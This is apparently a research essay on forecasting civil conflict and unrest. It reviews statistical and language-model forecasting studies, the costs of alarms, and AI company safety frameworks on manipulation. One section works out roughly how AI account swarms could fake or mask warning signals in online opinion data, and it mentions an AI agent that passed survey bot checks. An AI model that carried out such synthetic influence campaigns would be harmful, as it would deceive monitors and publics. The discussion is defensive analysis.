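Mueller and Rauh (2021), in *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, separated easy cases from hard ones when forecasting, one month ahead, whether conflict deaths would begin in a country that had none at the time. In the month after a conflict ends, the chance that it starts again is close to 40%. Almost 90% of outbreaks come within two years of the last one. Once a country has gone ten years without a conflict death, its risk of an outbreak is about 0.2% a month.

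Mueller and Rauh trained their model on two kinds of information: the time since earlier violence, and more than 4 million newspaper articles, which software had sorted into 30 topics. They measured its performance with the AUC, on which 0.5 is no better than guessing:

| Information used | All outbreaks | Outbreaks after ten years without a conflict death |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict history | 0.92 | 0.53 |
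| News text | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.79 |

A forecaster could therefore report an AUC of 0.92 without being able to predict any first outbreaks. In calm countries, news data helped partly because stories about trade, the economy and international relations became rarer before first outbreaks. Stories about terrorism were almost twice as common before these outbreaks as in peaceful months. Adding commodity prices, or a set of variables like those used by Goldstone and colleagues, did not consistently improve the forecasts.

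An AUC of 0.79 is a real achievement, but outbreaks in calm countries are so rare that nearly all alarms would still be false. A model with about that AUC might catch 70% of outbreaks while raising an alarm in 27% of the other months. In 10,000 months in calm countries, it would catch 14 of about 20 outbreaks and raise about 2,700 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in 190 would be right. The definition of an outbreak is also broad enough to include a single death in a terrorist attack, but Mueller and Rauh found similar performance for outbreaks with at least 50 deaths.

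*The Promise and Pitfalls of Conflict Prediction* used two decades of detailed local records from Colombia and Indonesia, along with hundreds of yearly risk factors. Even with this data, its models predicted new outbreaks of violence poorly, though they reliably identified places where violence persisted. People also hide their opposition under a harsh government, so the most important information may not be in any record.

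Forecasting may be difficult partly because many political indicators come out once a year, while arrests, purges and censorship can change within weeks. Soltani, Springman and Wibbels (2025), in *New Approaches to Forecasting Civil Violence and Geopolitical Crises*, used software to find 20 kinds of civic event in more than 120 million news articles from 64 countries. They report that these monthly counts significantly improved forecasts of new conflicts, and that useful signs included elections, censorship and declarations of martial law. They also warn that tests on short periods can mislead, because if no conflict begins in two years, a model that never predicts one will look highly accurate.

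### Forecasting with language models

Language models can either turn news into inputs for a trained forecasting model or make the forecast themselves. *From Newswire to Nexus* (2025) took the first approach, using fine-tuned language models to forecast from news reports whether conflicts would escalate or de-escalate up to three months ahead. This removes the slow work of coding events by hand before each forecast, but performance differed considerably between escalation and de-escalation.

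Language models that make the forecast themselves have done poorly in published tests. Nemkova, Lingareddy and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?*, asked GPT-4 and Llama 2 what would happen in the following month in Ethiopia, Sudan, Somalia, Israel and Iran. When they sorted GPT-4's predicted death tolls into categories such as "stable conflict", it was right 83% of the time in Somalia, but its other scores there are exactly what a forecaster would get by giving the same answer every month. Supplying recent news and death counts cut GPT-4's average error in predicted deaths from 218 to 94 in Israel but raised it from 326 to 363 in Somalia.

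Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, ran a larger test in 22 countries. The question was whether deaths in the next 30 days would exceed the recent level by more than 30%, which happened in 132 of 660 cases. The score, F1, combines the share of alarms that were right with the share of escalations caught, and runs from 0 to 1:

| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Predict escalation every time | 0.333 |
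| Predict escalation if deaths have just risen by 30% | about 0.31 |
| GPT-4o, given only the country and dates | 0.333 |
| Llama 3.3, given only the country and dates | 0.374 |
| GPT-4o, also given recent event counts | 0.168 |
| Llama 3.3, also given recent event counts | 0.252 |
| Simple statistical model with eleven inputs | 0.402 |

The language models' predictions seemed to reflect a country's reputation more than its current condition. Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from the seven countries with the least English-language news coverage relative to the violence they suffer, including Myanmar and South Sudan. GPT-4o never predicted escalation in Belarus, Iran, Israel or Poland, and so missed all five escalations there.

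The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the statistical model received a summary of the previous month's violence while the language models at first received only a name and a date. The result with event counts is more telling, since both language models did worse with this extra information. Even the statistical model was not very good. It raised about 256 alarms, of which 78 (30%) were right, compared with the 20% expected from random alarms.

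GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 date from 2024, so these scores are weak evidence of what the models of late 2026 can do. Metaculus, a forecasting platform that runs contests for AI systems on general questions, found that the choice of model matters more than the instructions or software around it. Simple bots that used the newest models repeatedly finished near the top of its contests. Newer models may well forecast conflict better too, but the low base rates would still make it difficult.

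### Would variance or autocorrelation help?

None of these studies shows that measures of critical slowing down have improved a forecast. Two of the systems do use a measure of variability. CAST includes the standard deviation of violence over six months, and the statistical model in Nemkova's test includes the volatility of deaths. But neither ACLED nor Nemkova reports how accurate the forecasts would be without these measures.

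Even if those inputs improved the forecasts, the reason might not be that they detect a loss of resilience. The variance of a count normally grows with the count, so high variability may mostly show where there is more fighting, which the systems already have data on. A calm country may also have no violence in which critical slowing down could appear. Protest counts, trust in the police or the exchange rate might be better indicators.

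A fair test would compare a strong existing forecast, such as one that uses conflict history and news text, with an otherwise identical version that adds variance and autocorrelation. Researchers would choose the variable, the window and the method of removing trends in advance. Both versions would forecast every country in every month, including the many that stayed calm, to avoid the prosecutor's fallacy.

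Each indicator would have to use only data that existed on the day of the forecast. Smoothing that averages the months before and after each reading would add information from after that day, and so would conflict records corrected later. The researchers should also include the average level and recent trend of each variable in both versions. Otherwise, a gain from variance might only mean that protests had become more common.

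The record of Goldstone and colleagues gives an idea of what the test could find. Suppose a slowing signal appeared before 80% of onsets and in 20% of stable cases, and was unrelated to the four facts in their model. An analyst who acted only when the model and the signal agreed would have had about 14 true alarms and 47 false ones. Just under a quarter of the alarms would have been right, compared with 7% for the model alone, but the analyst would have missed four more onsets. With a weaker signal, present before 60% of onsets and in 40% of stable cases, only about 10% of the alarms would have been right.

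A small improvement in forecasting would be hard to detect in the countries where it would matter most. Mueller and Rauh's AUC for calm countries is 0.79, but the margin of error is wide, from 0.72 to 0.86, because so few of those countries had outbreaks. Researchers could first test the indicators on provinces, where CAST forecasts violence and outbreaks are far more numerous. But neighbouring provinces influence one another, so they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests, and violence in one province is very different from the collapse of a state.

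## What monitoring for nearness to a threshold would require

Nobody has shown that signs of slowing recovery improve forecasts of unrest, so monitoring a country for them would be an experiment. Some of the requirements would be hard to meet even with good indicators. Others depend on choices that a statistician can't make, such as how much harm from false alarms is acceptable.

### What to measure, and how often

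Global Tipping Points (2023), an international report led by the University of Exeter, identifies reliable, frequent data as the first need. It recommends a record that ideally covers at least 30 years, to show normal fluctuation. It also cites research on food crises in which frequent readings mattered more than fine geographical detail.

The same choice arises with surveys. Suppose a pollster can afford 12,000 interviews a year about trust in the government. One large yearly survey would measure the level of trust precisely but would not show how quickly it recovers, because a society that gets over a scandal in two months would do so long before the next survey. Twelve monthly surveys of 1,000 people would each have a sampling error of about 1.6 points. If real trust swings by about 2 points around its average with a month-to-month autocorrelation of 0.55, sampling error lowers the measured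 autocorrelation to about 0.34. If recovery then slows until the real autocorrelation is 0.90 and the variance has grown sixfold, the measured autocorrelation rises to about 0.8, so the change would still be visible.

Few countries have surveys like that. Global Tipping Points' *Early warning signals in social-ecological systems* (2023) notes that surveys and interviews are expensive, tend to be occasional, and are usually too far apart to detect a transition. A plausible system would therefore combine several sources:

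| What to measure | How often | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in government, police and courts, by phone or face to face | Monthly | Cost, and people who hide their views |
| Protests and riots | Daily, totalled by week | Counts rise when news coverage improves, and a police state may have none |
| Food and fuel prices, exchange rate | Daily | The government may fix them |
| Online talk about the government | Hourly | Platforms charge for the data, and fake accounts can distort it |

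Thirty years of monthly readings contain only six separate five-year windows, which is few for detecting a trend. In many countries, a record that long also covers several political systems. Tunisia's would begin under Ben Ali, so its early readings are a poor guide to normal fluctuation in 2026. South Sudan has existed only since 2011, so it doesn't yet have thirty years of readings as a country.

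Frequent readings can partly make up for a short record. According to Global Tipping Points, the best data for detecting an approaching food crisis came from a satellite that has measured soil moisture every 3.5 days since 2015, giving about 1,000 readings in a decade. But this works only for things that recover quickly from a disturbance. Asking people about their trust in the courts every three days would mostly record the same opinions again.

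Du Plessis and colleagues, who write about climate tipping points, describe how to find out which data sources are worth paying for. Analysts withhold one source at a time, repeat the forecasts, and measure how much worse the forecasts get. They also recommend repeating the analysis on data prepared in several defensible ways, because filling gaps and smoothing can change variance and autocorrelation. The cascades that Ashwin and colleagues simulated are a reason to monitor the economy as well as the government's popularity.

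### When an alarm is worth acting on

A response costs some amount C whether or not a crisis follows. If a crisis does come, the response averts a loss B. If none comes, the response may do some extra harm F, such as making people ignore the next warning. If p is the probability of a crisis after an alarm, acting pays when

p > (C + F) / (B + F)

The cost of missing a crisis enters through B, because a missed warning loses only what a response could have saved. The figures below are invented, for a country where a crisis would cost many billions of dollars:

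| Response | Cost (C) | Loss averted if a crisis comes (B) | Extra harm if none comes (F) | Pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular talks with the opposition | $0.2 million | $100 million | none | 0.2% |
| Stocks of food and medicine | $10 million | $200 million | none | 5% |
| Emergency fuel subsidy | $400 million | $2 billion | none | 20% |
| Emergency rule and mass arrests | $1 billion | $3 billion | $1.5 billion | 56% |

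In the worldwide test by Goldstone and colleagues, instability began in 0.3% of cases without an alarm and in 7% of cases with one. Talks with the opposition are therefore worthwhile with or without an alarm, so they need no warning system. Du Plessis and colleagues make the same point about any action that costs nothing. Food stocks are worthwhile only after an alarm. The fuel subsidy would be worthwhile only if a second, independent signal raised the probability to about 23%, as in the hypothetical case at the end of the last section. No forecast of that kind comes close to justifying emergency rule. The table even overstates the case for emergency rule, since a crackdown can bring more people onto the streets.

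An alarm that is usually wrong can still be useful if the response costs less than the losses it averts. In that test, 93% of the 251 alarms were wrong, but stocking food only after an alarm would have cost $2.5 billion and averted $3.6 billion of losses, a net gain of $1.1 billion. Stocking food in every country every year would have taken 1,246 purchases, cost $12.5 billion and averted $4.2 billion. Paying the fuel subsidy after every alarm would have cost $100 billion and averted $36 billion.

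The gain from food stocks is fragile, though. If each false alarm also did $5 million of damage to the system's credibility, stocks would pay for themselves only above 7.3%, and the alarms achieved 7.2%. Global Tipping Points blames public mistrust partly on failed forecasts, such as the biologist Paul Ehrlich's 1968 prediction of mass famine and later predictions that oil production would soon peak.

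The right alarm level depends on the planned response, so a single level for everyone makes little sense. Du Plessis and colleagues suggest a "dashboard" with a separate setting for each decision-maker. An aid agency that could move supplies cheaply would want an alert at a 5% risk, while a finance ministry considering a subsidy would want one only at a much higher risk.

Time also limits the choice of response. If officials need a month to decide on food stocks and three more to ship them, a warning ten weeks ahead comes too late for food, though mediators could still be sent. Forecasts that extend a trend in recovery rates are most reliable over short periods, so they would mainly help people who can respond fast.

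If an alarm prompts a subsidy and the subsidy prevents an uprising, the alarm will look false. Whoever runs the monitoring system would have to record what people did after each alarm. Otherwise, warnings that helped prevent an uprising would be counted as false alarms.

### When artificial accounts write the data

Online talk is the cheapest of the four sources and provides the most frequent data, but it is also the easiest to corrupt. Suppose 10,000 genuine posts a day mention the government, 30% of them are critical, and that share normally swings by about 2 points. To fake a loss of resilience, an operator would have to add slow waves of about 4.5 points, which would raise the variance sixfold and the autocorrelation from 0.55 to 0.90. That would take about 700 extra critical posts a day at the top of a wave and 1,800 extra favourable ones at the bottom, with no change in public opinion.

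The same method can hide a real warning. When the critical share climbs to 33%, adding 1,000 posts that praise the government brings it back to 30%. An operator who offset the slow swings in this share but left the quick ones alone could keep both indicators looking normal while the country's recovery from shocks slowed. An AI swarm would be better at this than an older botnet. Unpopular governments have the most obvious motive to do it.

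Filtering out suspicious accounts first only partly solves the problem. Schroeder and colleagues expect attackers to train swarms to imitate the statistical patterns of genuine grassroots movements. Real protesters also post in coordinated bursts, so a strict filter could remove the evidence the monitor is meant to detect. Schroeder and colleagues propose letting users label and report suspected swarms and pooling the reports into an early-warning grid, but they acknowledge that swarms could file false reports against genuine opponents.

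Even genuine accounts can give a misleading picture of public opinion, because in much of Africa the people online are richer and more urban than the rest of the population. In their October 2026 paper on Africa, Schroeder and colleagues warn that journalists, election monitors and policymakers who use social media to gauge the public mood may mistake synthetic consensus among people who are online for national opinion.

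The safest rule would be never to raise an alarm from online data alone. Phone and face-to-face surveys, market prices and counts of people in the street are much harder for an AI swarm to alter. Online surveys, which Global Tipping Points lists among the promising sources, are less safe than they were in 2023. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent that passed nearly all the standard checks for careless or automated answers. Designers of a monitoring system could also add simulated swarms to old data and see whether the alarms changed, much as Schroeder and colleagues propose for testing swarm detectors.

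### Who else would use the warning

Monitors can't tell from autocorrelation whether a massacre or a free election is approaching. In December 2010, Ben Ali's interior ministry would have had the most interest in an alarm about Tunisia. Locating alarms by district instead of by country would help aid workers, but it would also show the police where to send troops.

The October paper proposes that efforts to detect manipulation protect political speech, let people post under verified pseudonyms, and come with strong legal protection against unmasking. It cites research on Egypt, where opponents of the regime used accounts without personal information and deleted their calls to protest afterwards. A monitor that archived every post would undo the deletions. But a monitor of resilience needs only totals, such as the number of critical posts per region per week, so it could discard names and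 text immediately after counting.

Rules like these depend on who enforces them. The October paper suggests "early warning and verification networks" under regional bodies such as the African Union, the West African bloc ECOWAS and the East African bloc IGAD, which already coordinate election observation and peace mediation. The networks would look for emerging influence campaigns, particularly around elections and ceasefire talks, and civil society would take part to keep the networks from becoming tools of censorship. However, these bodies are made up of governments, including some of those likeliest to misuse a warning. Membership is also least dependable where it is most needed, as Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger left ECOWAS in January 2025. The Ethiopian government already uses the language of fact-checking for its own propaganda, and it could use the language of early warning in the same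 way.

The monitoring system would be safer if a research institute outside the country ran it, as PRIO and ACLED do with their conflict forecasts. The institute would have no power to act on an alarm. This would protect protesters, but the institute would have to persuade someone else to send food.

### Publishing the alarm

A public alarm can help cause the transition it predicts. Du Plessis and colleagues note that in financial systems, knowing that a transition is coming can do damage long before it happens. If investors read that a government may fall, they sell its currency, and the price of imported bread goes up.

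In politics, a warning is dangerous because it can change what people believe about each other. In the conformity model with peer pressure K = 1.5 and hardship H = 0.15, 12% of people want change. If an official warning convinced everyone that more than about 34% did, dissent would rise past that level and keep rising, and the forecast would come true. A trusted warning could do this more effectively than fake accounts, because people have reason to believe it. Such beliefs could also have the opposite effect, as they did among the Hong Kong students.

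Keeping alarms secret avoids this problem but gives a government that receives them an advantage over its opponents. One compromise is to publish risk estimates for every country every month, as VIEWS does. A slightly higher number in a long table is less likely to start a panic than a special announcement, and the opposition sees it at the same time as the police. Du Plessis and colleagues suggest that in some settings a brief warning with the information critical to a decision could come first and a fuller assessment later, with the uncertainties stated clearly. For unrest, the wording might matter more than the order, because "7%" and "the country is near a tipping point" could describe the same estimate.

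### Monitoring the campaigns instead

Another approach is to monitor AI influence campaigns directly. In January 2026, Schroeder and colleagues proposed an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of academic groups, non-governmental organizations and multilateral institutions. It would standardize evidence about campaigns, using narrowly defined, privacy-protecting data and reports from journalists, civil society and whistleblowers. An impartial body would investigate severe cross-border incidents and publish verified reports, which national regulators could use as a basis for sanctions. The October paper still describes its regional networks as something to build.

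Unlike a monitor of societies, an observatory doesn't need a 30-year record or an estimate of where a threshold lies. Campaigns are far more common than collapses, so its staff could learn from their mistakes. Its findings are about fake accounts, so they give the police less to use against citizens, although a government could still accuse a real movement of being a swarm.

But the observatory would miss unrest that has nothing to do with AI, which so far is most unrest. Its reports alone also would not show how much a campaign matters. The 200,000 Chinese accounts that X found in August 2026 were apparently harmless in the United States, but a far smaller network might matter in a country already close to a threshold. Judging a campaign's importance would require reading the observatory's reports alongside an estimate of each country's risk.

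### What company frameworks and the EU code cover

AI companies publish frameworks for deciding when a model's abilities require stronger safeguards. Several mention manipulation, but none sets a threshold for the state of a society.

| Document | Manipulation | Threshold for it |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework*, version 3.1, April 2026 | Included, as exploratory | One level of model capability |
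| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Included, as exploratory | None |
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.4, July 2026 | Not among its thresholds | None |
| Anthropic, *Frontier Compliance Framework*, December 2025 | Included | Tiers of model capability |
| EU *Code of Practice*, July 2025 | Included | Companies define their own |

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has the most specific wording. A model reaches the level if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in certain high-stakes settings, making severe harm more likely than it would be without generative AI. The company added this level in September 2025 (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). The framework also provides for "early warning evaluations", but these assess how close a model is to a level of ability, not the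 condition of a country. The tests behind the level measure effects on one person at a time, so they would not detect synthetic consensus. In a study that Google DeepMind (2026) describes, researchers randomly assigned participants either to talk with an AI that tried to steer them or to a comparison group, then measured changes in their attitudes and behaviour.

Google DeepMind recommends only moderately strict protection against theft for a model at this level, partly because the harm would come slowly and societies could defend themselves. This argument is reasonable for a country with a free press and solid courts but weaker for a fragile society with poor defences.

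OpenAI removed persuasion from its main safety framework in April 2025. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quotes one critic who called this a mistake and one researcher who found it reasonable, partly because the risk is hard to test before release. OpenAI argued that persuasion needs society-wide solutions, a defence that the blogger thezvi found unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. Manipulation is back in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet EU and Californian rules. The document's definition of manipulation includes influence operations and election interference, but it has no risk tiers for them, while cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control have three each. OpenAI prefers to watch for misuse after release. Its definition of severe harm includes contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single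 incident, which suits sudden events such as riots better than a gradual loss of trust over ten years.

Anthropic comes closest to naming the danger, in a footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that counts "fundamental destabilization of global systems" among the catastrophic risks the policy concerns. But the policy's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research. Anthropic deals with manipulation in a separate document for meeting legal requirements, the *Frontier Compliance Framework*, which ranks models by capability.

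The European Commission's *Code of Practice* (2025) is the nearest thing to a common rule. Providers of the most advanced models who sign it must assess four named risks, including harmful manipulation. They set their own risk tiers, mainly by model capability. According to the information site EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies may also comply with the law in other ways, and the Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on 2 August 2026. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), the Code requires companies to consider data that do not depend on the model when they identify risks. Data on a country's recent instability could qualify, so the Code leaves room for social conditions.

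Companies understandably set thresholds for models, since they can test a model but not a country such as Mali. Yet a mediocre model could matter more in one country than the best model does in another. To account for this, a company could watch more closely for political misuse in countries that public forecasts rank as high-risk, especially before elections. This would require no new science, cost little and do little harm if the forecast was wrong, so even a 7% alarm could justify it. It would not address misuse of models that people download and run themselves.
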